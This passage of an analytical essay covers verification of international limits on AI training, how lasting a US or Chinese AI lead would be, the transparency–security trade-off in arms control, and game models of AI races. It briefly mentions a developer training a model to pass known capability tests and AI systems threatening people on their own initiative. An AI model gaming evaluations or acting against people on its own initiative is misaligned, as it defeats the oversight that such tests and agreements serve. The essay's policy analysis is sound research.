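The proposal has an obvious weakness in that a watermark identifies only the weapons of states that follow the rules, since a cheat can leave it out. Inspectors would still be unable to tell an unmarked military model from a civilian one. The cartel would conduct audits, but audits of military AI could reveal the same secrets that made an inspectorate unacceptable. The rocket precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the superpowers put their missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and any help to arms control was a side effect.

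Vaynman and Volpe concede in a footnote that the cartel would work only if any secret lead is short and brings a limited advantage, and if the first state to reach AGI does not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. Under those conditions, a government would already have much less to fear from a secret training run. The cartel would also not limit how powerful a model anyone may train, so it could not replace a binding limit for a government worried about superintelligence itself.

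### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general is a poor candidate for arms control, but they make an exception for superintelligence. They expect building it to require the very largest data centres, which rivals could see with satellites and other intelligence tools of their own, known as national technical means. They also argue that superintelligence cannot be part of the economy or the armed forces yet, because nobody has built it. Inspectors would therefore see few unrelated secrets, especially if the state kept its training clusters separate from the computers that run its military AI. Advocates of compute limits make a similar case, since large training runs require many chips and a lot of electricity.

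Part of the disagreement is about what inspectors need to find out. Vaynman and Volpe are mainly concerned with whether a system is civilian or military. But under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a training run of 10^25 is a violation whether the model is for hospitals or for missiles. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so inspectors have to establish the purpose. A ban on all enrichment would make any enrichment plant a violation, but countries would lose the civilian fuel. A compute cap has the same drawback, because it forbids large civilian models along with military ones. Licensing still requires inspectors to judge each run, so a state might accept a cap but refuse licensing.

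Even a cap requires inspectors to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. The same chips can do both, and a satellite image of the building would not show what they were computing. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that normally answers customers' questions could switch to training and complete 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours at rated speed, provided the connections between its chips were fast enough. Speed of conversion is one of Vaynman and Volpe's four tests, and by that measure training is very hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

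A large data centre is therefore evidence of a violation in itself only if a dangerous run needs far more computing power than any company would build for ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread a run across many sites or make it much smaller. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a result that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 4×10^24 in five years. Ten thousand H100s running at their rated speed could do that in about five days.

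Who builds the system also matters. Katzke and Futerman envision a state project separate from ordinary business. Vaynman and Volpe expect private companies to stay in the lead, in which case the first superintelligence might be the next version of a commercial product and share much of its code with models that banks and armies already use. Inspectors who examined that code would also learn about those models.

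Two trials could help settle the dispute. In one, analysts would use satellite images and electricity records to try to identify which of a set of data centres were training large models. In the other, inspectors would measure the size of a training run at a volunteer company, and a separate team would try to reconstruct the company's methods from what the inspectors saw. If the analysts succeeded, or the second team learned nothing useful, a cap could fall outside the dead zone. If the analysts failed and the second team succeeded, Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism would apply even to the largest training runs.

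## How lasting an AI lead would be

How much an honest state has to fear from undetected cheating depends on how long a lead in AI lasts. It loses little if a secret training run puts a rival six months ahead and the gap then closes, but a single undetected violation could decide the contest if whoever gets ahead stays ahead for good.

Suppose each side receives the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma once a year for ten years. If both keep the limit, each gets 3 a year, or 30 in total. A cheat gets 4 a year while it is ahead, and its victim gets 0. Once the victim catches up, the limit collapses and both get 1 a year. If the lead lasts one year, the cheat ends up with 4 + 9 = 13, less than half of what it would have got if both had kept the limit. The victim ends up with 9, only 1 less than if there had never been an agreement. The lead would have to last nearly seven years for the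 cheat to get more than 30. A permanent lead gives the cheat 40 and the victim nothing.

### How a lead could become permanent

In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that if China cannot get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most capable models, at least for a while. He wrote that it was unclear whether this lead would last, but that because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring such a large military advantage that America had to build it first.

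AI research is mostly software work, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes, so a model that can program on its own can help build its successor. The successor is better at research, so the next model arrives sooner. The argument for a lasting lead is that the first country to start this process would pull away from one still relying on human researchers.

Suppose two countries follow the same path of improvement, with the follower seven months behind, and the first step takes 12 months. If every later step also takes 12 months, the follower is always about 0.6 of a step behind. If each step instead takes half as long as the one before, because better models speed up the research, the leader finishes its fourth step after 22.5 months, when the follower has finished about 1.6 steps. The gap has grown to 2.4 steps, though the follower is still seven months behind.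 If research became harder and each step took twice as long as the one before, the gap would shrink to less than a tenth of a step by the time the leader finished its fourth.

Acceleration by itself therefore makes a lead larger without making it longer. The lead becomes permanent only if the follower runs out of something it needs, such as chips, or if the leader uses its advantage to stop the follower from catching up. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists four capabilities that advocates of AGI expect it to provide:

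- military and cyber weapons against which other states cannot protect themselves
- defences that would make their owner invulnerable, even to a large nuclear strike
- economic growth fast enough to transform the balance of power
- tools for manipulating a rival's politics

With any of these, a leader might sabotage its rival's data centres, or force the rival to close them, during the seven months before the rival reached the same level.

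### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

Fearon gives a reason to doubt the last part of this argument. He argues that a state could dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival only if it could carry out a disarming nuclear strike or stop almost every warhead, and he thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy several submarines at the same time, along with mobile launchers, bombers that may already be in the air and buried stocks of spare warheads. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to perform as planned. If the plan had 1,000 essential steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37%. If each worked 99.99% of the time, the chance would be 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. Without a rehearsal, the attacker could not know which figure was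 right, and even an AI's simulation would depend on assumptions that nobody could check.

Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer. A cyberattack on the defender's command systems might work for a time, but the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored control.

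Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the systems that track them. A state facing a very good missile shield could also smuggle small bombs into the other country or place them on the seabed. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

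Great wealth would not be enough either. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

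If Fearon is right, a state that cheated on an AI limit could become richer and better armed but could not force the United States or China to give up its own AI programme. The honest state would have time to recover. But his argument depends on how quickly that state responds. He accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's nuclear forces more likely to succeed, and that governments might be slow to adapt those forces. If new submarines took ten years to build and the cheating state needed two to exploit its lead, the submarines would arrive too late to help.

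Fearon also makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of officials and leaders, because no number of isolated computers would protect against that, but he considers such an AI fanciful. He argues that if people may assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere at once. Racing to get such powers first would make no sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with them.

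Fearon's argument does not cover some dangers. An early lead could still help a state take territory that its rival would not risk nuclear war to defend, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own initiative. If a government wants a limit mainly because it fears losing control of superintelligence, the survival of nuclear deterrence will do little to reassure it.

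### What leaders expect a lead to bring

Vaynman and Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important milestones in AI at about the same time. They also expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible, because companies have commercial reasons to publicise them. Any state that did get ahead would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last, which they think would discourage it from dramatic action.

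Visibility is the weakest of these assumptions. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months before releasing them, and a state breaking a treaty would have much stronger reasons for secrecy. Uncertainty may restrain a leader that doubts its own strength but frighten a follower that has to guess how far behind it is. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's progress.

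Mueller's point that leaders act on their expectations also applies to how long a lead would last. A government convinced that its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might attack the rival's data centres, chip factories or researchers, even if the advantage would have lasted only a few months. The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter it, because a state that is losing the race may gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a better one. Mueller compares such a state to Japan in 1941, which went to war out of desperation. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it.

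The same reasoning applies to a treaty. If Beijing believed that a one-month American lead would be permanent, it would demand inspections good enough to catch a one-month violation. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do, but notes that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate because large promises attract investment. Governments may therefore be getting their view of how decisive a lead would be from those who gain the most by overstating it.

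Chinese leaders may also be less worried than participants in the American debate suppose. Mueller suggests that they might let American companies reach AGI first, copy what they can and expect to use the technology better. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Beijing would then have less reason to fear secret American training, but also less to gain from a limit. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation, according to VOA.

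### How large the gap is now

The research organisation Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many tests into one index. On this index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over those years, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The strongest open-weight models on its index came from Chinese companies, so people often treat this figure as the gap between the United States and China. However, the average difference in score was 8 points, which suggests a longer gap. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points amount to almost seven months of progress.

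The difference shows how much the estimated lead depends on the method. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models at irregular intervals, and a follower's score rarely matches an earlier model's exactly. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. That puts it between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, which scores 153.5. Kimi is more than eight months behind when measured against GPT-5 but five months behind when measured against Gemini 3 Pro. Rather than compare individual models, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each group of models and compare the lines.

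Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of task each can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* adds that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy. Mozilla also calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 to 15 months. That probably won't happen, because copying becomes less useful as the gap narrows.

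The gap also varies by skill. On hacking and other cyber tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Comparisons of test scores make the race look much closer. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed". According to the index, the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025, and Anthropic's best model was ahead by only 2.7% in March. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from about 15% earlier in the year. That figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark with Anthropic's 83.4. But only three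 of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. Nobody can convert two points on a test into months, either, without knowing how hard the remaining questions are.

The Stanford and Epoch findings conflict. Stanford counted DeepSeek-R1 as briefly matching the best American system in February 2025, but Epoch's index never shows a Chinese model in the lead and scores R1 about three points below OpenAI's o1, which came out a month earlier. Epoch's index is better for judging how long a lead lasts because it draws on more tests and uses the same scale over several years. It probably still understates the American lead, because it dates each model from its public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead because American companies hold models back while Chinese companies rush theirs out.

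The latest reporting suggests the gap may be widening. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls tighten and American companies make their models harder to copy. Together, these figures suggest a gap of four to nine months, with no clear trend.

### How often the lead changes hands

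Individual companies don't hold a clear lead for long. On Epoch AI's index, Google took the top score from OpenAI on 18 November 2025, lost it on 11 December, regained it on 19 February 2026 and lost it again on 5 March. The last three changes came from differences of about one point, and the uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide, so some of these changes may be noise.

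This turnover among companies is weaker evidence about how long a country's lead would last. Google and OpenAI are both American, compete for the same researchers, and have access to similar numbers of chips. A government could reasonably conclude that no American company will stay ahead of the others for long and still expect the United States to stay ahead of China.

### Has progress begun to feed on itself?

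If AI were already accelerating its own development, the best scores should be rising faster and faster. Epoch AI found that they have risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason through a problem before answering. Models without this training had improved by only 6 points a year, so progress did speed up, but the new method explains the change. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 9.4 points higher than GPT-5 did eight and a half months earlier. That is about 13 points a year, close to the trend.

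This is evidence against strong acceleration up to that point, but it does not rule out weaker acceleration. AI may already be doing useful research while new discoveries become harder to make, and the two effects could cancel out. The index also has no natural unit, so a rise from 150 to 160 may matter far more for research than a rise from 130 to 140. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so the same models show steady progress on one scale and exponential growth on another. The index covers only models that companies have released, while the first signs of self-improvement would appear inside a company.

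### Why the past may be a poor guide

Chinese companies have stayed close to the leading American companies with far fewer chips. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American companies have about 16 times as much computing power. On past trends, that advantage should have produced a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. ChinaTalk thinks they gain still more by waiting, because training data becomes cheaper and ideas leak out.

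A follower can only distil a leader's models if the leader lets others use them. If an American company kept its best system for its own research, Chinese companies would have nothing to distil, and their lag could grow to the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates they would face on their own. American companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around these measures. Programming is especially hard to protect because customers can see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. It is also the skill that matters most for automating research.

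Automating AI research would also make keeping up depend more on chips and less on human talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and talent has helped the country make up for its shortage of chips. If AI systems did the research, the number of researchers would depend on how many copies a country could run. A country with 16 times as many chips could then have 16 times as many researchers, as well as more computing power for their experiments. The record so far comes from a period when people did most of the research, so it cannot show whether a follower could keep up if AI systems did it.

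Past lags also describe rivals that were all trying to advance, whereas a state that keeps a limit stands still until it learns that the other has cheated. If 16 times the computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives a little over three months, so a hidden run at ten times the cap would put the cheater about 11 months ahead. This is a rough guide, since the institute's estimate compares whole companies rather than single training runs. The honest state could not copy a model it didn't know existed, and the cheater could extend its lead with further runs until it was caught.

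An honest state that discovered the cheating could catch up quickly if it still had the chips and the knowledge to train at the same scale. Ten thousand H100s could repeat a run of 10^25 FLOP in a few weeks. An agreement that leaves both sides with large, declared data centres shortens the lead a cheat can expect, but it also gives each side the means to break out of the agreement. If both sides had agreed to dismantle their chips, a side that secretly kept a stock would gain a much longer lead, because its rival might need years to rebuild.

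## Why fear of cheating alone does not explain the rarity of arms control

States that fear secret cheating could let each other's inspectors in, but they have seldom done so. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Governments spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of the world's output.

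In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find the scarcity of agreements as puzzling as war itself. Two states that build up their forces to strengthen their bargaining positions could agree on the same settlement without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation, that each fears the other would arm in secret, is incomplete because an honest state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access to look for weapons. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, the other side would detect a violation at once, without having to trust its rival or know whether it wanted security or dominance. Fear of cheating can therefore explain the lack of agreements only if something also stops states from accepting inspection. Coe and Vaynman argue that the obstacle is the danger that inspection will also expose military weaknesses, a problem they call the transparency–security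 trade-off.

### A model of secret arming

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may arm and state A tries to find out whether it has. They share something worth 1 in each period, and the game continues indefinitely. Each period runs as follows:

1. A either takes costly action against B, such as an attack or an arms race, which ends the game, or offers B a share.
2. B chooses whether to admit inspectors, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
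3. If B accepts, it decides whether to try to arm in secret. The attempt may succeed or fail.
4. If the attempt succeeds, B reveals its new strength to demand a larger share. If it fails, A may still detect it. A never receives a false alarm.

Without a deal, B keeps inspectors out and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or attacks. Under a deal, A offers B a larger share in return for B's restraint, and withdraws it if it catches B arming. A deal without inspections, in which A relies on spies and satellites, can work only if

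δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols mean:

- δ is how much B values a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, or what the two states together save by avoiding arming and conflict. It is also the most that A can offer B as a reward for complying.
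- k is the cost of an attempt to arm.
- W is what B can expect once it has armed.
- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses.

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, which is the chance of success times the prize, W − V, minus the cost of trying. The left side is B's expected loss. B loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, because the deal is then over, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

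Suppose, for illustration, that δ = 0.95, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and S = 2. All future periods together are then worth 20, so the surplus is a tenth of everything the two states have to divide. If the prize is 5, the right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.85. The left side is 0.38 + 1.52τ, so a deal can work if A detects at least 31% of attempts in each period. If the prize is 15, the right side rises to 2.75. The left side cannot exceed 1.9 even if A detects every attempt, so no deal can work.

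That second result seems to contradict one of Coe and Vaynman's main claims, that a deal would always be possible, however large the prize, if inspection had no harmful side effects. Their proof assumes that λ and k are very small, which means that A can react before B has had much chance to succeed. If λ is 0.05 instead of 0.2, a detection rate of 29% is enough even for the prize of 15. But they also say that a deal would be viable if B could arm swiftly and A could respond only slowly, which is hard to reconcile with the proof. When λ is 0.2, B can accept A's generous offer and still have a one-in-five chance of winning the prize before A can respond.

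Whether an AI treaty works could depend on how quickly inspectors detect violations. A secret training run on ten thousand H100s might take only twelve days, so inspectors who checked once a month could detect every violation and still be too late. Checks would need to be frequent enough to give the other side time to respond.

A limit on AI would restrain both sides. Coe and Vaynman model this case in an appendix, where each state can arm and monitor the other. The surplus from a deal must then give both states a reason not to cheat. If both face the temptation in the first example and the surplus is still 2, each must detect 87% of the other's attempts to cheat, instead of 31%. If the surplus doubles because both states save the cost of competing, 31% is enough again.

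### When inspection weakens the inspected state

In the example with a prize of 5, suppose A could expect 12 from a conflict and B could expect 6, with the remaining 2 lost in the fighting. If B armed, it could expect 11. A's spies detect only 10% of attempts to arm, which is too few, so B would have to admit inspectors. But what the inspectors learn may help A in a war, and A might then prefer to attack.

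B can also break this deal by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, which is worth about 6.9 to it. The deal must therefore leave B at least 6.9 of the 20, so A can receive at most 13.1. A could expect 12 from a conflict even without the inspectors' information. If that information adds more than 1.1, no division of the 20 will satisfy both states. B can foresee this, so it refuses inspection even if it does not intend to arm.

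Suppose inspectors would detect half of all attempts to cheat and learn secrets worth 0.5 to A. The deal still works. A demands a larger share, which leaves less to reward B, so the detection rate A needs rises from 31% to about 37%, still well below the inspectors' 50%. But if the same inspections took them through bases that house unrelated weapons, and what they learned there were worth 2 to A, B would refuse. If stricter rules cut the value of that information to 1 but also cut the detection rate to 30%, inspection would become safe for B but no longer reassure A. Neither version produces a deal, although both states would prefer a deal to conflict.

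The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. But a state could turn the material into a weapon quickly, at any of many military bases, and disguise the work as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to see far more to verify the second ban. The trade-off also depends on the inspected state. If civilian companies own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on the country's affairs, inspectors will learn few new secrets.

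### The evidence from three arms races

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to confirm that it had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the inspectors, and the United States concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found that almost all the obstruction involved sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but inspecting them would have exposed his security arrangements. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

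In captured recordings of private meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether a new request from inspectors would endanger the regime. This is strong evidence because they were not speaking for a foreign audience. Koblentz found nothing to support the more familiar explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. For that to be true, Washington would have had to leave Saddam in power once it was satisfied about his weapons. Iraq also planned to resume its programmes when sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay for good.

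In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their largest warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count the ships under construction. The British Admiralty thought inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could not measure small excesses in tonnage, but the Admiralty expected to notice large ones.

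Aircraft and soldiers were harder to count. A factory that made civil aircraft could soon make bombers, and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspection could have worked, since the Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France considered the results reliable. But Britain did not want inspectors to discover how few weapons it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", because France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that inspections would show Japan how weak American defenses in the Philippines were.

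Coe and Vaynman also found little evidence in conference records or internal British and American discussions that governments had limited warships because they considered them offensive. Their explanation accounts well for which weapons the treaties covered, but less well for how long the treaties lasted. The limits broke down in the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned them, even though warships had become no harder to count.

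Cold War officials described the trade-off in almost the same terms as the theory. In 1951 the CIA wrote that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. It recommended restricting inspectors' access to technical data, although unrestricted inspection was the only way to ensure full Soviet disclosure. In negotiations on a nuclear test ban, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, according to the national security site War on the Rocks. Inspections would have helped distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, which seismographs could not always do, but would also have given each side opportunities to spy. The treaty signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests.

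Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the SALT I agreement in 1972, after a missile freeze proposed in 1964 had failed. The two sides could count launchers by satellite but not the missiles themselves, so they limited launchers. This fits the theory, but Coe and Vaynman also note that a freeze in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union behind, a relative-gains objection that inspection could not have answered.

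The best test is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the governments made inspection safer and then reached an agreement. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could easily miss them. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology and advanced radar. The CIA suggested having no inspections.

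One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The missiles had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes. For the factory gate, American engineers developed a scanner that measured the second stage through the missile's closed canister, so inspectors could identify an SS-20 without learning the details of an SS-25. The Soviets watched closely to make sure it revealed nothing more. They later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

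Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspection. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) explains that they had once worried not only about military threats but also that openness would lead their own people to question the Soviet system. By the mid-1980s they thought they needed less secrecy. Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, still objected that inspectors would see the poor state of Soviet forces in Europe, but the politicians overruled him. Because the scanner arrived at about the same time as this change in attitude, nobody can say how much difference it would have made under a more suspicious Soviet leader.

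Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Some would have happened anyway because of unequal gains or because governments wanted to dominate their neighbours.

### Why a distrustful state might still sign

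The trade-off does not explain when governments become willing to accept the risks of inspection. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that they are more likely to do so when political upheaval in a rival state makes them less sure of their old assumptions about it. A new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest can have this effect even if nobody knows whether the change is for the better.

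Suppose a deal with inspections is worth 2 to state A if state B complies and 0 if B cheats, because A would then have exposed its secrets for nothing. Having no deal is worth 1. If A is 90% sure that B will cheat, it refuses. If a change of leadership in B lowers that estimate below 50%, A signs, although it still has serious doubts about B. Vaynman calls this risking, and expects such agreements to include extensive monitoring. The opposite case is hedging, in which states that used to rely on informal understandings become less sure of each other and write down formal rules with light reporting requirements.

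Vaynman's main example is again the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in Miami and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had noted that Reagan was in serious trouble at home after the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 midterm elections. Vaynman acknowledges that precise accounts of the Soviet side are scarce, so she has to infer what Soviet leaders concluded from Reagan's political trouble.

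Her theory is encouraging for AI in one respect: Washington and Beijing need not trust each other before they agree to limits. But if each now strongly expects the other to cheat, their agreement would be of the risking kind and would need the intrusive inspections that are hardest to make safe.

### What inspectors of AI could take away

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a system in which international inspectors would visit data centres to count chips, check them for tampering and audit security. Inspectors who only counted chips would learn how much computing power a country has and where it is, which could help an enemy choose targets. Checking what the chips are doing would reveal more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that checks on compliance with rules about models, data and code would have to protect company secrets, state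 secrets and personal data. If the armed forces used the same data centre, inspectors might also discover what the military used AI for.

Stolen AI secrets differ from most of the secrets in Coe and Vaynman's cases. In their theoretical model, A exploits what it learns by attacking or arming, which ends the deal. A government that copied an AI system's weights (its parameters) or a better training method could use them immediately and keep the agreement in force. B might therefore refuse inspections that would pass the theoretical model's security test. The leading country would usually have more worth copying, so mutual inspection could also narrow its lead, giving it a reason to object even if it expects no attack.

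The INF negotiators solved a similar problem by measuring one thing and hiding everything else. Researchers hope to do the same for AI with computations that reveal only their result. In the basic method, described in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), both sides examine and agree on a piece of code, which then runs on one side's private data. The other side sees only the answer, with proof that the agreed code produced it. Unlike a human inspector, the code can be written to retain nothing else. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the method on private data from more than one organisation. It can also keep the inspector's tests secret, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer who knew the questions could train its model to pass.

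The demonstration involved organisations that wanted it to succeed. It relied on confidential computing, a commercial technology in recent Nvidia chips that keeps data hidden while a computer processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against relying on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China were trying hard to break it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial systems and ones that could resist a government with physical access to the machines.

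Either government might also suspect that chips designed by the other contain a hidden weakness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of what a cluster has computed without a processor that both sides trust. That evidence would still need checking, which Harack suggests doing in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. While training a model, a state would record cryptographic commitments, which act as fingerprints of its data without revealing it. It would later bring the data to the centre, where comparing it with the commitments would show whether the state had substituted anything. This avoids handing secrets to an international agency that a rival might infiltrate, as the CIA did in Iraq, but it concentrates both countries' most valuable secrets in one building.

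Even perfect privacy would protect only the computers that a state had declared. To rule out a secret cluster, inspectors might have to enter a military base or an intelligence agency's data centre whose only secrets might be unrelated to AI. An honest state would have the same reason to refuse as Saddam had at his palaces, and its rival could easily mistake the refusal for guilt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites. That would make the declared centres safer to inspect, but it would not settle disputes about suspicious buildings elsewhere.

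A simpler rule could reduce how much inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could have checked compliance without inspectors, but the cost to the civilian economy might have been too high. A cap on all large training runs involves a milder version of the same trade-off.

Katzke and Futerman argue that control of superintelligence could succeed even if the trade-off remained far from ideal. Coe and Vaynman's inequality shows how. With the earlier numbers, no detection rate could prevent cheating for a prize of 15 when the surplus was 2. If both governments thought a race dangerous enough to put the surplus from avoiding it at 10, a detection rate of about 11% would be enough, so inspectors could see much less and still reassure both sides. A government that expected to win the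 race safely would put the surplus much lower, and would therefore demand more intrusive inspections from a rival with the same secrets to protect.

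## Game models of AI races and AI agreements

Coe and Vaynman built their model for weapons in general. A model of a race to powerful AI must also include the danger that the winner will cause a disaster that ruins everyone, including itself. Researchers first used such models to study how much safety rivals would give up to win. More recently, they have studied when rivals would agree to stop and whether they would keep the agreement.

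### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

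Suppose two teams know that they are 0.3 apart in capability, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.2. That would give it almost a 20% chance of success, while letting the leader win would give it nothing, so it would take the gamble. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, where the follower could not win even with no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5 instead, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.6, because the follower's expected payoff is 0.3 whether it gambles or lets the leader win. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

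Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five, if all teams know each other's capabilities.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge itself could be dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

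| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
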